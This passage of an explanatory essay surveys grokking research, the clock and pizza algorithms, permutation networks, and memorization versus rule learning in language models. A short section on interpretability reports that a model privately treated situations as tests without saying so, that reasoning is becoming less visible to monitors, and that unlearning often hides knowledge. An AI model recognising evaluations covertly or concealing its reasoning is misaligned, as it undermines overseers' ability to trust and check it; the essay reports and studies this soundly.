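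Ungrokking favors the efficiency account. An account of how networks leave lazy training explains how they learn useful features, but gives no obvious reason for them to lose those features when someone removes training examples. The critical dataset size explains the loss, and Varma and colleagues predicted the effect before they saw it. The experiments with output scaling and ⊥Grad mainly concern the delay. They show that a network can reach the rule quickly if it starts in the right regime or stops using its updates to raise its confidence, which is compatible with the rule being the more efficient solution.

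The similarity-based method described in *Emergence in non-neural models* is the hardest case for any account based on weights or circuits. It groks modular arithmetic without a neural network, so the paper concludes that neither weight size nor circuit efficiency can be the general explanation. Its features also improved during periods when neither the training loss nor the test loss did. This fits the broad idea that models generalize only once they have learned the right features, but not the suggestion in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that networks start to learn those features because that is the only way left to reduce the training loss. The result leaves open whether efficiency is the right explanation for transformers trained with weight decay, where ungrokking remains the best evidence for it.

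## Networks that give the same answers by different algorithms

Two networks can answer every possible question correctly and still work differently inside. The table for addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 cells, so researchers can check that two networks get all of them right and then compare how they compute the answers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers on this table. One had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, and the other had attention fixed to give a and b equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers around circles. The first appeared to use the rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The second could not multiply waves in its attention layer and used a different procedure, which they call the pizza.

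At each frequency, the pizza takes three steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as the clock does.
2. Find the point halfway between them, which requires only addition.
3. Find which line through the center of the circle the midpoint lies on. Each possible answer has its own line.

The third step works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. On a seven-hour clock at frequency 1, four pairs add up to 2, not counting changes of order:

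| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

The two directions are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line. Doubling either angle and subtracting any full turns gives 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2 on the circle.

A network can double an angle using absolute values, which pairs of ReLU neurons can compute. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The midpoint for 5 + 4 has coordinates (−0.56, −0.70), so the first coordinate of the result is 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the second coordinate, 0.79. The point (−0.14, 0.79) lies at about 100 degrees, close to the number 2 and far from 1 and 3. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this step.

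The resulting score for a candidate answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which lowers the score when a and b are far apart on the circle. The second is the clock's score. For 3 + 6, the right answer scores 0.22, whereas the clock would give it 1. If a and b were exactly opposite each other, their midpoint would be the center, which lies on every line, and the pizza would give every answer a score of 0. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

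### Measurements that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues used the two formulas to design measurements that a program can apply to any trained network. One of these, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the encoding of a with how it responds to the same changes in the encoding of b. The pizza algorithm begins by adding the two encodings, so it doesn't matter which one changes. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

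The other measurement is distance irrelevance, which uses only the logit of the correct answer for each pair. It groups the pairs by their difference a − b and calculates

distance irrelevance = average spread within a group / spread over all pairs

where spread means standard deviation. If the distance between a and b completely determines the logit, as in a pizza with one frequency, the result is 0. A value near 1 means that distance explains almost nothing. A perfect clock would give every correct answer the same logit, leaving no spread to compare, so in practice a clock's value describes the irregularities of a trained network.

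| Measurement | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For the last row, the researchers removed everything but the main circles from the embeddings. With just one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network had three further circles, on which numbers nearly opposite on a main circle lay close together. With all six circles, it answered every sum correctly.

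Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm, those with a lot learned the clock algorithm, and the change from one to the other was sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. The researchers suggest that this is because extra width strengthens the other layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks fell between the two types, possibly because they used the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

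The Clock and Pizza algorithms don't cover every solution. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work.

### Matrices or cosets

In the clock and pizza case, researchers attributed different algorithms to different networks. A dispute over permutations concerns networks of the same design, trained on the same task. Given two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects, the networks learn to find the single permutation that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and the order in which two are combined can change the result.

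According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, the networks turn each permutation into a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For each candidate answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal of the result. This total, called the trace, is largest when the candidate is right. Adding by rotation is a special case that uses 2×2 matrices, and its trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

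The paper's main network used two sets of matrices. One represents each permutation as a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces from these two sets explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with that approximation lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of their 120 possible dimensions, which matches the total of one number per permutation in the first set and 16 in the second.

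In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test whether the answer belongs to a particular subset of permutations, called a coset. One coset is the set of 24 permutations that move an object from place 1 to place 5.

A neuron can test for this coset by adding two numbers. The first permutation moves the object from place 1 to an intermediate place, and the second brings an object from an intermediate place to place 5. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron codes the five possible intermediate places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation, and as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the other. The codes add up to zero exactly when the two places are the same, which means the combined permutation moves the object from place 1 to place 5. ReLU sets negative totals to zero,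 so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. There are 25 such moves, and knowing which of them a permutation makes identifies it.

Across 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most were almost constant within each coset. Stander and colleagues also changed the five-object networks in ways that the coset account makes predictions about:

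| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. That makes sense if the neurons are testing for zero, since ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and the absolute value doesn't. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices 1 and −1.

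The logits could not have shown which algorithm the network used, because either one could produce the same pattern of scores. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that the correct answer and the candidate send to the same place, minus 1. Counting the simple cosets that contain both permutations gives the same number without the subtraction. The correct answer therefore has a trace of 4 and a count of 5, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap has a trace of 2 and a count of 3.

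Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts are incomplete. One doesn't explain the step that the ReLU neurons perform, and the other doesn't determine the weights closely enough to show that the network will answer correctly. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and the network uses a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, so each neuron shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. This also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

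Wu and colleagues tested each account by using it to prove that a network must reach a certain accuracy, without running the network on every input. Among 100 networks trained on five objects, their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time of a full check. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one doesn't refute it, since the method of proof may underestimate accuracy. By this standard, about half of the networks remain unexplained. The team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets and got similar results, so those experiments are weaker evidence for the coset account than they seem.

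A later proof supports part of the matrix account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* shows that for any finite group, including those of clock arithmetic and permutations, training almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation, a set of matrices that can't be split into smaller ones. Each neuron uses only the simplest kind of combination of its representation's matrix entries, the same form that Wu and colleagues found. The proof covers networks that square each neuron's input and are trained on the complete table. It doesn't show that the network as a whole multiplies matrices.

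### A proposal for one abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the clock, the pizza and simpler networks without attention all follow one general plan modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For instance, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two cosets have just one number in common.

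A prime modulus such as 59 can't be broken into smaller ones this way. The paper therefore introduces approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. A neuron responds when the answer is in its approximate coset. Combining the approximate cosets of several frequencies narrows down the answer, much as frequency 35 ruled out the closest wrong answers at frequency 14 modulo 113. The paper proves that ReLU neurons in the first layer must behave this way if their weights form waves, and it confirms the wave pattern in networks with one to four layers.

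The proposal also connects addition with permutations, because an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one. The idea that the same plan describes networks trained on other groups is a conjecture. For modular addition, the paper compares the clock and pizza algorithms to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers went further and argued that the clock and the pizza don't differ even at the lower level (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the signals entering the hidden neurons in trained networks of both types that Zhong and colleagues had released. If a network had added the angles by that stage, as the clock description says, the signals for a given frequency would form a circle, and pairs with the same sum would fall on the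 same point. Instead, the signals in both networks filled a disc, the shape that midpoints make, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in each. The neurons in the clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Their proof assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products of the two. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' finding that two attention heads in their network multiplied waves. A shared shape at one layer also doesn't account for the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits and gradients. The result is good evidence that the networks are more alike than their two names suggest, but weaker evidence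 that they run the same algorithm throughout.

### How finely to describe a mechanism

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the same mechanism. At the coarsest level, every network with perfect accuracy computes the same table. A finer description separates networks that store the table from those that combine several rough clues about the answer, and a still finer one separates networks that add angles from those that use midpoints. Two clocks with different key frequencies are different mechanisms if the description includes the frequencies. At the finest level, where every weight counts, almost any two training runs produce different mechanisms. *A Toy Model of Universality* similarly distinguishes strong universality, where networks share features and circuits, from weak universality, where they share only general principles, and its evidence favored the weak form.

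Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations of a network are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They argue that this definition makes sense only relative to a chosen level of description. To test whether two networks share an explanation, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. They count the two networks as equivalent if a network's internal signals are at least as similar to those of the other network as to those of its own variants.

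Sun and Toneva tried the test on known algorithms. They wrote programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and checked the result, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same program scored high on the test. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01. Similarity between mechanisms can therefore be a matter of degree, and two programs can be different algorithms at one level and versions of the same method at another.

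Comparing internal signals can also mislead. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The simplest such network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 produce the same output as weights of 1 and 6, but the signal between them is twice as large in the first network. In larger networks of this kind, Braun and colleagues could make the internal signals form almost any pattern, including the outline of an elephant, without changing the output for any training input.

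Requiring resistance to noise in the weights limited this freedom, but requiring low error on new inputs or resistance to noise in the inputs did not. In the small example, adding equal random errors to both weights disturbs the output least when the weights are equal, at about 2.45 each. Networks that tolerate such errors must have internal signals that reflect the structure of the task. Some differences between networks with the same outputs are therefore arbitrary, while others affect what happens when the weights change.

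The training method can change how many neurons carry out an algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varied the learning rule, which determines how strong a learning signal each neuron receives and how that signal changes its weights. Every learning rule that led to grokking on modular addition produced the same wave-based algorithm rather than the pizza algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it out differed greatly. With the standard rule, the first hidden layer relied on the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When every neuron received an equally strong signal, the number rose to 254. Held-out accuracy was 99.8% with the standard rule and 97.6% with equal signals.

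The standard optimizer concentrates the work in some of a layer's neurons because a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough to offset weight decay. Of eight other optimizers tested, only Nero, which adjusts the signal separately for each neuron, spread the work across the layer. This made networks more robust to random deletion of neurons. The concentrated networks could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. Two networks with the same algorithm and nearly the same accuracy can therefore behave differently when damaged or retrained.

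### What an observer can learn from outside

Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish a clock network from a pizza network if both answer all 3,481 sums correctly. Someone who sees the logits can calculate distance irrelevance without examining the network's internals. But the permutation dispute shows that even a complete record of the logits can fit two different algorithms.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that in some cases such trials provide no evidence. They built two small systems of noisy units, each either 0 or 1. In the first, each of four units reads the other three and should switch to 1 if an odd number of them were 1 a step earlier. The units do this correctly between 78% and 85% of the time. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets one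 unit and reads an output two steps later.

In the first system, the input affects the output by three routes. Each of the other three starting values affects it by two routes, and those effects cancel, because adding the same value twice never changes whether a total is odd or even. The output is therefore a noisy copy of the input, which is right 57.8% of the time. In the chain, the output is right if both copies are right or both are wrong, which also happens 57.8% of the time. But internally, every unit in the first system influences every other, while the chain carries information in only one direction.

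He and colleagues measure the evidence from an experiment by D*, the average amount of information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim about it false. A test that wrongly confirms such a claim with a probability of at most α needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials to confirm a true one. For the two systems, input-output trials at this delay have a D* of zero for the claim that the first is interconnected in this way. No number of them can establish the claim. Recording one unit inside the system as well produces odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials. The proof is limited to the chosen delay, and every such tie that the team constructed breaks under some other recording or intervention. It therefore doesn't show that mechanisms are unknowable, only that particular experiments can't reveal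 them.

The team also looked for such differences in networks produced by ordinary training. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Each network had six hidden units and read six-digit sequences, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the running result, the researchers stopped a network after three digits and replaced some units' values with values from a run on three other digits. If the network then finished as though it had read the other digits, those units were carrying the result.

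The smallest set of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This variation wasn't visible in the networks' scores, which were all perfect. But it only shows that the networks differed in how many units held the result, not that they used different algorithms. The count also depends on the 90% threshold. During the training of one network, it dropped from four to three when the success rate of a set of three units rose above 90%.

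Language models showed the same kind of variation. The team examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small model, that differed only in their random seeds. All ten were between 91% and 99% accurate at picking the right name to complete a sentence. One attention head was enough to carry the answer in two runs. Four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three, and the smallest set found in the last run had five.

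Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Researchers commonly estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the true value. A study by He and colleagues tested this practice on six versions of the language model GPT-2, using false claims that a circuit of a given size was sufficient. The circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The method accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

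## Memorization and rule learning in language models

Researchers trained the addition-table networks on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, and they knew the rule in advance. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, usually going through it about once, and has no single rule to find. Experiments on small transformers trained on invented facts fall between these two cases, because the researchers still control all the training data.

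### Chaining and comparing facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on questions that chain two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and included all 40,000 facts in the training set. They built chained questions from 95% of these facts, using some for training and others for testing. The other 5% were chained only in test questions, to check whether the network could apply the chaining rule to facts that appeared only singly in training.

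The network fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the unseen chains built from facts that appeared in other training chains, but its accuracy on them came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On chains of facts that had appeared only individually in training, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, the researchers traced how information moved through the network. They changed one word of a question so that its answer changed, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied one internal state from the changed run into the original run and checked whether the output changed. They also decoded internal states into the words those states most resembled. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the connecting item, here Barack's wife. The upper layers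 then looked up her year of birth.

The network fails because it needs the second fact in its upper layers, but training leads it to store a fact there only if the fact appears as the second link of some training question. With facts that had appeared only on their own in training, the network still found the right connecting item but had no second fact in its upper layers to retrieve. A variant that shared weights between layers generalized better to such facts.

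The generalizing solution here includes a procedure for combining facts, but the facts are arbitrary, so the network still has to store them, some of them twice. Wang and colleagues used this storage requirement to explain the timing of grokking. If φ is the number of chained training questions per single fact, a network that memorizes everything stores 1 + φ items for each single fact, while a network that chains facts stores at most two. In the main run, φ was 7.2, so memorizing took 8.2 items per fact and chaining took at most 2. At φ = 18, memorizing would take 19, and the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen chains of familiar facts before it had finished fitting its training set.

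Doubling the number of entities while keeping φ fixed doubles both totals, so their ratio stays the same. In the experiments, the delay, measured in passes through the data, also stayed the same. Wang and colleagues therefore argued that the mix of training data is critical, rather than its size. This revises the idea of a critical dataset size but keeps the efficiency account behind it. Unlike in modular addition, though, the generalizing solution takes more capacity as the number of facts grows.

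Later work disputes what the network does before it groks. Wang and colleagues found that the connecting item was already present in the middle layers before grokking but had little influence on the answer, and they inferred that the network was mostly recalling memorized answers. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He and colleagues report that, on familiar data, networks that had not yet grokked already followed the same route as grokked ones. They argue that grokking brings memorized facts into a reasoning structure that already exists. Their transformers share weights between layers, which may explain the disagreement.

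For comparison questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes and trained a network to identify, for example, which of two entities was younger. The network again generalized only long after fitting its training set, but this time it also succeeded with entities whose values had appeared in training only as individual facts, not in comparisons. The lower layers looked up both values in parallel and the upper layers compared them. Since both lookups happened in the same layers, one stored copy of each fact was enough.

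In a harder version, the researchers withheld the values of some entities and gave the network only comparisons between those entities and others. The network had to compare two entities whose values it had never seen. It got 99.3% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024 but since superseded, scored between 11% and 37% with the relevant facts in their prompts.

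The researchers examined the inside of the network and found that it had inferred most of the missing values. For example, if an entity is older than everyone with age value 6 and younger than everyone with age value 8, its value must be 7. When the network answers a question about that entity, it looks up a stored value that no training example stated. A network can therefore store the result of an inference it made during training, so "stored" and "computed" are not strict opposites.

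### Delayed improvement during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-weight model trained on ordinary text. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The researchers could therefore record which experts a passage used at each layer, a sequence they call the passage's pathway.

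They sampled 10,000 training passages from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They counted a passage as memorized from the first checkpoint where its loss fell below a threshold and then stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks, after removing the 10% of test questions the model was most likely to have seen in training.

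Different passages reached the memorization threshold at different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many passages had reached it. In mathematics and code, far more passages had been memorized before scores rose than in the other two domains. Li and colleagues then grouped passages by when the model memorized them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and paired the groups whose texts were most similar. In the four mathematics pairs they show, correct answers came after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorized later. They call this local grokking because each group of data goes through it on its own schedule.

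"Memorized" has a much weaker meaning here than it does for an addition table. In their robustness checks on chemistry, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the word or word fragment that comes next, and 1.5 to about 22%. A model that had stored a passage word for word would have a loss near zero on it. They also chose the thresholds so that between 20% and 25% of passages would qualify as memorized before the final checkpoint.

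Because the model sees most text only once, it can "memorize" a passage before training reaches it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization. They also test the model on a different task from the one it was trained on. The model learns to continue text and then, after further tuning, answers benchmark questions, whereas Power and colleagues tested networks on missing cells of the table they were trained on. Local grokking is thus a delay between a plateau in one kind of performance and an improvement in another.

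The selection of test questions also makes the curves look more like grokking. The analysis focuses on questions that the model ends up answering consistently and groups them by the checkpoint at which it starts to do so, so any group will show a jump at that checkpoint. How far the jump lags behind the training loss is more informative than the jump itself, but the lag depends on how the researchers paired the groups.

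The pathways provide evidence that the model changed internally. At each layer, Li and colleagues listed the most heavily used experts until their combined share reached 70%. They compared two passages' pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For instance, changing experts 3, 1, 5 into 3, 7, 5 takes one substitution. Early in training, nearly all passages had the same pathway. The pathways diverged as the model memorized passages, then became more alike within each domain even though the loss had stopped falling. The early layers changed most, while in the final layer the pathways grew further apart.

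Two checks make it less likely that this was a side effect of a general change in routing. The distance between mathematics and code passages did not decline steadily, and how evenly the model spread its work across experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

A second measure, consistency, compares the experts that a single passage uses in neighboring layers. Li and colleagues correlated both measures with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

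| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pathways | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Consistency of a pathway | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

These correlations are limited evidence because they cover only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. That leaves at most a handful of points, and any quantity that changes steadily over that period will correlate strongly with accuracy. The same problem weakened the early warning signals for modular arithmetic. The published formula for consistency also gives higher values to more erratic routes, which conflicts with the positive correlations in the table.

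Li and colleagues support the link with a theorem that ties simpler routing to better generalization. The theorem assumes one layer, a fixed router and experts that stay close to their starting weights, whereas the finding concerns routes that change during training in a model with many layers.

The study is good evidence that a language model can keep reorganizing itself while its training loss is flat, as the network trained on arithmetic modulo 113 did during circuit formation. It is much weaker evidence that the model replaces stored answers with rules. Passages that share experts may share a computation, but the study doesn't identify that computation or test what happens without it.

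### Ordinary addition

Addition is one task on which researchers can compare large models with the small networks directly. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a circle can't represent them completely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models represent a number a as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

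A fixed set of weights maps these nine values into the model's internal signals. The straight line encodes the size of the number, the circle with period 10 encodes its last digit, and the circle with period 2 encodes whether it is odd or even. The periods were chosen partly because they stood out in a Fourier analysis of the model's number representations. The paper is more cautious about long periods, and 100 was included partly because people write numbers in base 10.

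Such a code contains enough information to add 36 and 59. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of every number ending in 5. Suppose a model scored candidate answers as the modular networks do, with equal weight on all four circles:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
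| **95** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods rule out the nearest wrong answers, but the circles can't separate 95 from 195 and barely separate it from 85 and 105. To tell these apart, the model needs the straight line or some other estimate of the answer's size. A rough estimate is enough, because if the last digit is 5 and the total lies between 90 and 100, the answer is 95.

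*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that periodic components are causally important for a model's predictions, so the model seems to use this kind of structure, not just encode numbers with it.

But periodic components don't show how the model gets each part of the answer. It could find the last digit by adding angles, or it could look the digit up in a stored table of sums for all 100 pairs of digits and write the result in the same periodic form. It could also estimate the size of the answer with a rough rule, such as that a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98. The model might combine these methods in a single sum. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene on the model's intermediate steps, as Nanda and colleagues did for the network trained on addition modulo 113.

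### How much of a large model researchers can read

No one has an account of a leading language model as complete as the one for modular addition, and producing one is no longer the main aim of some of the best-placed teams. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Neel Nanda had led the work on the network trained on addition modulo 113.

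Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now gives priority to research that can help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written steps are becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach an answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning.

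Translating internal activity into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful explanation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools are also better at showing what a state contains than how the model produced it. A description that mentions 95 wouldn't show whether the model had recalled the number or worked it out.

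Other researchers are more hopeful about reading the mechanism itself. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. His colleagues at Goodfire then studied an open mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

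How well this extends to other models is less clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have sparser activity but still leave researchers more to explain for every word. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

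Hilton's estimate and the Goodfire results can both be right, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer. In modular addition, they knew that the neurons carried waves before they could explain how the errors of different neurons canceled. In a large model, researchers face that problem for every kind of question the model can answer.

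### Judging a model or judging an answer

Even this partial knowledge makes it hard to call a whole model a memorizer or a reasoner. The comparison network of Wang and colleagues looks up a stored age to answer how old an entity is, but looks up and compares two ages to answer which of two entities is younger. Their other network can chain two facts only if the second fact appeared in a chain during training. Small networks trained on sums that include some wrong answers learn a rule and also store the errors, and a language model has far more capacity for such mixtures.

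Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because a model may fail a question whose answer it still stores. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

We should therefore judge rational credit for something narrower than the whole model, such as its answers to one kind of question, or even one step within an answer. On the output view, we would ask how the model would answer other questions of the same kind. On the mechanism view, we would look for the process that produced those particular answers. On either view, evidence that a model adds by rotation gives it no credit for its answers in chemistry, and the fact that it memorized a birthday is no reason to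 deny it credit for a sum.

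## Whether the two networks refute judging by outputs

Suppose we save two copies of the network that learned addition modulo 113. The early copy comes from just after the network fitted its 3,830 training sums, and the late copy from after cleanup. The early network recalls its training answers, the late one works them out by rotation, and both get every training sum right. This suggests a short argument against the output view:

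1. The early and late networks give the same answer to every training example.
2. The late network deserves rational credit for those answers, and the early network does not.
3. If rational credit depended only on outputs, two networks with the same outputs would deserve the same credit.
4. So rational credit does not depend only on outputs.

The conclusion follows only if "outputs" means the same thing throughout. But in step 1 it means answers to training examples, while in step 3 it has to mean everything the output view counts, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

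### The objection from held-out sums

The two networks don't have the same outputs in that wider sense. The late network answers the 8,939 held-out sums correctly, and the early one gets most of them wrong. Even if the early network treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 alike, this helps only with the roughly 30% of held-out sums whose reversed form was in the training set. The networks would still disagree on more than 6,000 of the 12,769 possible sums.

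Judging outputs by what a system would do therefore already distinguishes the two networks and favors the late one, as step 2 requires. The argument defeats only a view that considers just the observed training answers.

It is hard to find anyone who holds that narrow view. The closest view in the philosophy of mind concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes an "occasional conception" of intelligence, on which anything that gives sensible replies on one occasion counts as intelligent. A machine that typed at random could meet this standard by luck. Shieber calls the view a straw man that nobody, to his knowledge, has defended.

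Step 2 also supports the argument less than it seems to. Some people will reject it because they think neither network is the kind of thing that can be rational. Those who accept it usually do so because the early network fails on new sums, which is a fact about its outputs. Step 2 would count against the output view only if the two networks still deserved different credit when they did equally well on new sums.

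Even step 1 is true only of the two networks' answers, because the logits that produce them may differ. In the run that Varma and colleagues followed, for example, the correct logit kept rising after the network had fitted its training set. A defender of the output view who counts logits as outputs could therefore deny that the networks match even on the training set.

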